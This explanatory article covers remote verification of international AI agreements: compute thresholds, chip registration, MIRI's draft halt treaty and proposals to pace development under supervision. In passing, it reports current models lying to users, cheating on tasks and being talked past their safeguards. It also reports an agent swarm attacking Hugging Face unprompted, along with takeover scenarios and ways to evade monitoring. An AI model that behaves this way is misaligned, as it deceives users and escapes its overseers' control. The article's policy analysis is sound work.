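# Remote supervision of AI development and deployment under an international agreement

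## What it means to supervise AI at a distance

Remote supervision of AI under an international agreement is a proposed arrangement in which an outside party monitors a country's largest AI projects and judges whether they follow rules the country has accepted. The outside party could be an international agency or a rival state, in which case the two states would check each other. Either would work mostly from a distance, using satellites, measuring instruments, electronic reports and cryptographic evidence, and would send inspectors only at intervals. It would monitor the training and mass-scale use of the most powerful models, both of which happen in data centres full of specialised chips.

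No international regime for supervising AI remotely exists. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue has no verification or enforcement mechanisms, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026). There are many designs for a regime, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight from 2024 and 2025 and found that they overlap heavily and rely largely on control of the hardware.

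### Chips, weights and the size of a training run

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is the unit for counting them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their rated speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, published by Epoch AI, lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion of these operations a second. Operators install chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply power, cooling and the fast links that let many chips work on one job. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts.

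The big developers have far more than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess of 16 million in operation worldwide, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. A supervisor who watched only those three companies would miss at least three quarters of the world's capacity.

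AI chips are used for training and inference. In training, a program feeds data into a model and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary chips can run the model. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, points out that most chips used for inference can also train models. So if a government says its chips only answer customers' questions, somebody needs to check that claim.

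The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A thousand chips running for ten days therefore count the same as ten thousand running for one. MIRI calls size a useful, though imperfect, proxy for what a model can do, since the most capable models tend to come from the largest runs. A developer also knows roughly how big a run will be before starting it, but can't test the model until it exists. A rule can therefore be written to cover models above a certain size, leaving the harder question of what they can do to later tests.

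Four of the eight proposals give figures, which vary widely. The last column below is calculated from the H100's rated speed. No real run sustains that speed, so actual times would be a few times longer.

| Size of training run | What the proposals attach to it | Time on 10,000 H100s at rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins, in the strictest proposal | 8 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition, in the same proposal | 14 hours |
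| 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibition in one proposal, licensing in two others | 6 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibition, in the two that license from 10²⁵ | 19 months |

At the same rated speed, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 10²⁵ FLOP in about fifty minutes. The proxy also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve, because models can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that any threshold will have to be lowered over time to keep covering the models that worry people.

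### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

An agreement might, for example, require any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to pass agreed tests before it is widely deployed, such as a test of how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses a similar rule.

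Monitoring is the collection of information about what the developer does, such as power readings, chip counts, reports of training runs and test scores. Verification is the judgement that someone draws from this information, such as whether the model now serving customers is the one that passed testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) defines verification in arms control as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying. Enforcement covers whatever prevents, stops or punishes a breach, from chips that block unapproved work to trade sanctions.

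Writers do not always separate monitoring, verification and enforcement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as part of verification. Baker and colleagues exclude enforcement from verification, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which judges whether states keep their nuclear commitments and refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. The distinction is worth keeping because a regime can do well at one task and fail at the next. It might have perfect power readings that nobody can interpret, or a clear finding that nobody will act on. Many findings will also be ambiguous, and for these Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the chips in question. Refusing to cooperate could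 itself count as a breach.

In terms borrowed from computer security, the party that must show it complies is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. Distance makes the verifier's job harder. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) contrasts a developer who interrogates a system under its own full control with an outsider who depends on signals from whoever operates it. The operator may lie, but it also has legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as protecting its weights and algorithms from theft. The verifier has to keep some information secret too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that a test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and that a prover who has seen the questions can train a model to pass them.

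### Why most proposals start with computing power

Nobody can yet reliably tell whether an AI model is dangerous by looking inside it, though that would be the ideal check. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the independent scientists on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, makes this point and proposes computing power, or "compute", as a more promising thing to check.

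Compute is necessary for frontier AI, and the amount used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large-scale development needs a great deal of physical equipment, usually in big clusters. It is excludable, meaning that someone can withhold it, since a chip is in one place at a time, unlike data or an algorithm, which anyone can copy. It is quantifiable in operations per second, memory and connections between devices. Its production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

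Other inputs do worse on these counts. Baker and colleagues observe that electricity has many other uses and that stored data and algorithms take up very little space, so accounting for either would be more intrusive than accounting for chips. But small quantities of compute are harder to detect than large ones. Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and that an agreement would have to cover them or limit what they can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concedes that excludability is also politically awkward, since some countries already use export controls to exclude others.

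Compute may not remain a useful means of supervising AI indefinitely. Baker and colleagues think blocking a given capability forever is probably unviable, because chips and algorithms both keep improving. In their view, verification gives governments time at the frontier to understand each new capability and prepare defences before it spreads.

### Four claims a verifier must establish

Suppose a developer declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, submits the model, passes the tests and puts it on the market. Baker and colleagues break the question of whether the country has kept the rule into four claims, each of which rules out a different way of cheating.

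1. *Declared work is what the prover says it was.* The developer could have submitted a tamer model than the one it sells. It could also have understated the size of the run and escaped the tests altogether.
2. *Declared work has the required properties.* An honest declaration can still describe a breach, for instance a model that failed its tests and went on sale regardless. This check is only as good as the tests, and MIRI judges that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing the evaluators.
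3. *Known data centres are fully accounted for.* Chips that the developer lists as serving customers might spend part of their time training a second model. The declared workloads have to add up to everything the chips could have done.
4. *There are no hidden data centres.* This includes scattered collections of chips under one controller that together amount to a large cluster.

If all four hold, no large-scale breach has taken place. All four are necessary because of the word "only" in the rule. Showing that one particular model passed its tests would be much easier, and the developer would gladly help. To show that no untested model is in wide use anywhere, the verifier must also account for everything else.

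A regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will pick the easiest route. If a verifier would catch 90% of breaches of each of the first three kinds but only 30% of hidden data centres, the chance of catching a determined cheat is close to 30%, unless a hidden site costs so much that the cheat prefers a breach that is more likely to be caught. Several small breaches could also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues would address this by setting the limit for each check lower than the limit for the whole, perhaps at half.

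No single device addresses every claim on the list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which adopts the same scheme, proposes installing equipment on the link between a data centre and the outside world. This proposal addresses the first and third claims, supplies raw evidence for the second, and excludes hidden computing power from its scope.

The scheme covers only "large-scale" AI activity, by which Baker and colleagues mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. An intelligence service that ran an untested model for a few dozen analysts would fall below that threshold, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may not need mass deployment to be dangerous.

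### What a distant supervisor has to work with

The channels differ in how much they still depend on visits to the site. Satellites and other intelligence collection need no consent and nobody on the ground, but they show the broad shape of a facility and little of what its chips compute. Devices left on site, such as cameras, power meters and taps on the cables between chips, can report continuously, but someone has to install them and return to check for tampering. Chips can also produce signed statements about their location or software. In principle this requires no visits, but Baker and colleagues would add random inspections for chips that can reveal tampering but not resist it. With cryptographic evidence, a prover gives the verifier a short fingerprint of its data in advance, so the verifier can later confirm that the data has not changed. Harack and colleagues still want both sides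 to inspect the hardware that produces the fingerprints. Whistleblowers are already on site, and interviewers need access to staff but not to the machine rooms.

Remote supervision is a matter of degree. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites, and four include verification built into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and impossible to do continuously. The remote instruments largely serve to cover the time between visits.

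Experts disagree about how soon remote supervision could become possible. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on verification hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic experts said it could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic said it was impossible.

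### Three positions

People want different things from international supervision of AI. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it wants an international agreement to prevent this, with supervision to verify that development has stopped. Others would let development continue under verified rules. They reason, as Baker and colleagues set out, that a cautious country would then not have to fear a rival cutting corners. Opponents, including President Trump, want no international supervisor. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he has declared the United States against "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

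Much of the disagreement is about facts. People dispute whether a supervisor can find undeclared chips, check declared work without exposing secrets, and follow a model into use. They also dispute whether anyone could stop a breach once it was caught, and whether the United States and China would ever agree to be watched. The answers matter differently for a halt and for a supervised pace of development. A halt leaves less permitted work to examine, but one large hidden cluster could defeat it. A supervised pace also needs detailed checks of declared work, because permitted and forbidden runs would share the same buildings. Some objections would remain even if the regime worked. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power.

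## The case for halting frontier development under international supervision

MIRI and its allies want governments to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and to supervise the AI chips that stay in use. Their best-known statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published two months later, turns the idea into a draft agreement of fifteen articles. All four authors belong to MIRI's technical governance team. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a draft moratorium, modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

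### The argument for prohibition

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and one that nobody controls would probably kill everyone.
2. Nobody can tell in advance how close developers are to building one.
3. Humanity would get no second attempt.
4. The danger is the same whoever builds it.

If all four are true, governments should stop development everywhere, well before it becomes dangerous, and allow it to resume only when someone has shown how to do it safely.

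A modern AI's behaviour comes from weights set automatically in training, rather than from code engineers write line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights why the model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still fail at much easier problems than controlling a superintelligence. Users can persuade current models to bypass their safeguards, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Soares argued in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) that an uncontrolled system would be deadly even if it hated no one, because it would compete with people for the same resources and win.

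This evidence shows that today's methods of control are unreliable. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and Scher and colleagues don't try to prove that. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for a halt. Many people in the field give odds of that order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at the top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A claim of 10% risk is easier to accept than a claim of certain extinction, but it supports a halt only if halting is safer than the alternatives by enough to justify its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the surrender of the American lead, possible leaks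 of secrets, and losses for industry and financial markets.

Some critics reject even the weaker claim. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion for a ban. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply in the same magazine, dismissed the takeover scenario as science fiction and warned that a ban could deprive humanity of tools such as a universal vaccine. MIRI's draft partly answers the objection about lost tools by allowing specialised AI for drug discovery, but a universal vaccine might need a general model more capable than the draft permits.

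The proposed limits are so low because of the lack of warning. Progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress in one step. The jumps could get larger if AI systems start to do most AI research. The timing is also uncertain. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's research scientists wouldn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

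Soares thinks people can't learn to handle AI from its accidents, as they normally do with dangerous technologies. In his view, today's AIs are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and the first one able to succeed would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

The last premise implies that a halt must cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The two countries would therefore have to hold back everyone else, and MIRI thinks a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could do so.

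### The prohibition and its thresholds

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development elsewhere. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a model for that ability, the draft relies on limits on the size of training runs and treats any unauthorised project above them as an attempt to build superintelligence.

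Article IV sets those limits. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it beforehand, open the code and data to inspection, and use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. Supervisors can examine the model partway through and pause the run if its abilities worry them. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, apart from authorised exceptions for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Models that existed before the agreement have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training.

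By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the frontier because nobody knows at what size models become dangerous and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of existing ships. Existing AI models would not have to be scrapped. The weights of many are public, so nobody could recall them, but the 10²³ ceiling would stop people from improving them much.

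This tolerance rests on a judgement from August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. Models have improved since. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, as Miotti recounted in Persuasion. Hacking is not AI research, but Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do catastrophic harm by running, supervisors must control its use as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures. They give this as a reason not to delay, but it is also a reason to think that their draft, which has few rules about the use of existing models, is already less adequate than when they wrote it.

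### Registering and supervising the chips

Article V requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Governments get 120 days to find and register the clusters, must update the register every 90 days, and must give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until supervisors certify their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into shared facilities, where the owners would use them over the internet.

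The 16-chip limit and the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling are designed to work together. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that needs no registration, performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at half the chips' rated 8-bit speed, which Scher and colleagues assume a well-run job achieves. At that rate, a training run reaches 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. With slower 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of rated speed, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. An unregistered owner could therefore easily break the reporting rule, but would need years to break the ban. The draft also counts chips joined by fast connections as a single cluster, so nobody could lawfully save time by linking several small ones.

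The same arithmetic lies behind a timetable for registration in one of the paper's appendices:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Authorities would reach clusters of most sizes at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run. This timetable is more realistic than the one in Article V, which allows 120 days for all clusters. The authors expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

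Article VI extends supervision to chip factories. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could normally buy chips from each other but would not normally sell them to non-parties. Controls on chip-making equipment would be stricter, because a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. The United States and China could also cap annual production.

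Article VII covers how registered chips are used. Operators could keep running existing models while supervisors checked that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues want this verification to be continuous and done on site at first, rather than remotely, because they think owners could get round current monitoring technology and expect chips that can reliably report their own activity to take another two to five years. Where supervisors can't verify what chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. If verification technology proved inadequate, this rule could shut down much of the AI already in use, as well as halting new development.

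### Falling thresholds and the limits on research

Thresholds have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability drops to a third each year. If that continues, the largest cluster allowed without registration would have to shrink at the same rate to keep the same protection, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would reach home computers in roughly four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

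They propose restricting the research that causes the trend. Article VIII covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A research division of the supervising body would decide which work to monitor and which to prohibit. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It*, also restricted research into every kind of AI other than machine learning. The later text restricts such work only if it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. This is fairer to researchers but leaves far more to the division's judgement.

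The restrictions would have to be very effective. To keep the limit above home computers for thirty years, they would have to hold algorithmic improvement to a factor of at most about 1.15 a year, instead of 3, even if home computers got no better. MIRI acknowledges that algorithmic progress and distributed training are core difficulties for verification.

Scher and colleagues think restrictions on research could be enforced because few people do frontier research. They estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The companion website's version had also proposed tracking researchers' whereabouts.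 Inspectors who found an unapproved technique in a declared run would have evidence of illegal research.

These methods would probably catch a big laboratory that carried on in secret. They would do much less against a handful of people, who Scher and colleagues concede might need only ordinary computers and a new idea. They reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep a job, so ending the funding and publication of this work would slow it dramatically. That seems right, but it is still a real risk to depend on nobody having a very good idea for decades. Some people also fear that such policing would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

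### Who would supervise

The companion website's version created an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of fifteen countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most council decisions needed a simple majority. By November 2025, MIRI's team had replaced this with a two-member Executive Council, the United States and China, to which other countries might later be added. The council acts only when both countries agree. It oversees a Coalition Technical Body that keeps the registers, monitors chips and training, tests permitted models, and proposes changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's head can change a threshold alone for up to thirty days.

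The newer design is more realistic about power but less independent. Under Article X, a country that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. Under the earlier design, a majority of the fifteen members could have ordered one. Now both council members, the United States and China, must agree, so each can block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, Scher and colleagues would have each of the two run its own verification effort, using its intelligence services and everything the technical body collects. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. If a breach is discovered, Articles XI and XII provide for dispute resolution, sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

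MIRI's May 2026 summary of the draft has the same thresholds and two-member council. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. They might begin by jointly pledging not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of major training runs, and later negotiate limits and run joint trials of verification.

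### How a halt would end

Article XV makes the agreement's duration unlimited, and none of the fifteen articles contains a test for lifting the ban. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, which they think could take decades to meet. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which means making an AI's goals match what people intend. Experts would need to agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Amendments need the consent of both council members, so either could keep the ban in place after the other thought it safe to proceed.

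A halt might delay the research needed to end it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked on using AI to speed up alignment research, and if that succeeded, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because AI systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and systems strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. Their draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but it's hard to see how anyone would build a convincing record of aligning powerful systems without building some, and they say little about how that would work.

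The halt might also collapse first. A country can withdraw with twelve months' notice, though it must then surrender or disable its registered clusters and chip-making equipment. The authors cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They accept that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

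### The campaign for a ban in 2026

The campaign has support well beyond MIRI. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. In February 2026 Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, made the same demand in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced similar legislation in the United States.

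Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes these bills and one that ControlAI has drafted for Congress, which would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue. It is easier to get support for that than for MIRI's draft. But a law that bans only superintelligence requires someone to decide which permitted project is about to produce it, even if nobody can tell how close superintelligence is. MIRI set much lower limits to avoid that decision.

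Miotti was responding partly to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had just called for "pacing" AI development. He thinks slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they aren't confident that it would be long enough.

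## The case for continuing development at an agreed, supervised pace

The company heads whom Miotti criticised share some of MIRI's fears, but they would rather slow AI development than stop it. They think developers can learn to make powerful models safe by studying them as they build them, if they have enough time. But a company that takes more time may lose to a faster competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no single laboratory could risk going first. Supporters of pacing therefore want limits that bind every competitor, and enough supervision for each to see that the others are complying.

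### How supervision could make restraint pay

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each either develop AI at the agreed pace or race. The invented numbers below show how well each rival does, with A's result first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't help if neither side can see whether the other is keeping it.

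Now suppose the rivals agree to pace, and a supervisor has a 60% chance of catching a secret racer before its lead becomes decisive. If the supervisor catches A racing, B starts racing too and both get 1. By cheating, A therefore gets 4 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, an average of 2.2, while B averages 0.6.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.2 |
| A races | 2.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

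If B is pacing, A now does better by pacing too, since 3 is more than 2.2. The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the supervisor catches the cheat in time. Let *G* be what the cheat gains by escaping, and *L* what it loses if the supervisor catches it, both compared with keeping the agreement. Cheating stops paying when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

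In the example, *G* is 1 and *L* is 2, so the supervisor needs a better than one-in-three chance of catching a cheat. A 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, as in the earlier illustration, would be slightly too low, because cheating would bring an average of 3.1.

Penalties can make up for weak detection. If sanctions raised *L* from 2 to 4, a detection rate just above 20% would be enough. A bigger prize requires better detection. If winning the race were worth 21 instead of 4, the supervisor would have to catch more than 90% of cheats. President Trump has said that "Whoever wins AI, wins", and leaders who believe that will want a nearly perfect supervisor before they agree. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, that reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model. The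 larger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for an agreement that both sides would rationally keep.

The second table also shows a limit of supervision. If A expects B to race, A still does better by racing, getting 1 rather than 0.6. Good supervision can keep an agreement going only once both sides trust it.

### The employees' letter and the plans that fill it in

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument as the one above, that no company or country can slow things down alone. The letter didn't propose a limit or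 name a supervisor. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support, not a pause.

Violations of a limit cannot be caught if nobody can check compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

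Three other proposals are easier to compare in detail. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, describes the first, Plan A. Dario Amodei set out the second in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The third, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is more of a preparation for pacing. Fist, Khan and colleagues published it in August as *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

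| | Plan A | Amodei | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Rapid progress driven by automated AI research | The use of new models to build their successors, and development that misses safety thresholds | Nothing yet; later, the riskiest automated research |
| Who watches | The United States and China, each auditing the other | Outside evaluators inside each company, and government | The US government and the public |
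| What they see | Licensed data centres and AI research | Internal systems, roughly as an employee sees them | What companies disclose, including incidents |
| What triggers a slowdown | The slower pace is the standing rule | A powerful new model, or a missed safety threshold | Automated research passing a danger threshold |

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which Vice President Vance read, predicted disaster if the race continued. *AI 2040* is also a scenario, but it is presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

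The two governments begin by taking control of nearly all the world's AI chips. They trace the chips to their final locations partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites". Each side can send auditors to the other's sites to check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. The equipment then shows each country what the other's data centres are doing.

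Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. This is more optimistic than the two to five years that Scher and colleagues expected, or the five years that Harack and colleagues expected. The blog's author has recommended grants to groups working on the technology, so he knows the field but isn't a neutral judge of it.

The missing 1.5% comes to about 240,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million in operation. If one party secretly gathered all of them and ran them at their rated 8-bit speed, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 24 days, or in about seven weeks with slower 16-bit arithmetic. Under a halt, such a cluster could be decisive because no one else would be advancing. Under Plan A, the lawful projects would keep advancing with most of the world's chips, and a hidden project would have to catch up with them. It might still manage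 to because, unlike them, it would be free to automate its research at full speed.

That restriction on automated research is the plan's main limit. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that Plan A would prohibit rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Progress would continue at closer to its historical rate. Kokotajlo thinks humans would more likely than not lose control of AI in the present race, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex for anyone to follow.

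#### Objections to its economics and transparency

The obvious objection to Plan A is that it would delay whatever benefits superintelligence might bring by ten years. Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had already attacked the plan and dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers", and that people could enjoy the growth only if they first avoided the risks.

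The strength of that answer depends on how large the risks are. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's estimate should readily accept a ten-year delay, but a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at a fraction of a percent has little reason to, especially if AI would otherwise bring cures for serious diseases sooner. Plan A would at least delay such benefits less than a halt would, since models would keep improving throughout the decade.

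People also disagree about openness. Kokotajlo wants "total research transparency" for AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* is sympathetic, because people could then learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them. It also describes Plan A as an arms control deal, and each country could much more easily trust the other's restraint if it could read the other's research.

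But cheats can also use open research, since a better training method lets a hidden cluster do more with the same chips. This is why MIRI's draft agreement would restrict much of this research and discourage its publication. Companies would also lose some of their advantage, because they compete partly on methods that their rivals don't have. This levelling seems to be part of Plan A's purpose. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries as one of the plan's main elements, along with slower research and greater transparency. Open research therefore addresses the worry that one company or country will get too far ahead. It does much less to address the risk of a hidden cluster, for which Plan A relies on having found nearly all the chips.

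### Amodei's three steps

Amodei writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to be worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is probably the best reason to prefer a supervised pace to a halt, which would leave researchers with fewer powerful models to learn from.

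Two developments changed Amodei's mind about timing. First, AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

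His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much as if they were employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training as well as afterwards.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law makes some forms of cooperation difficult.
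3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

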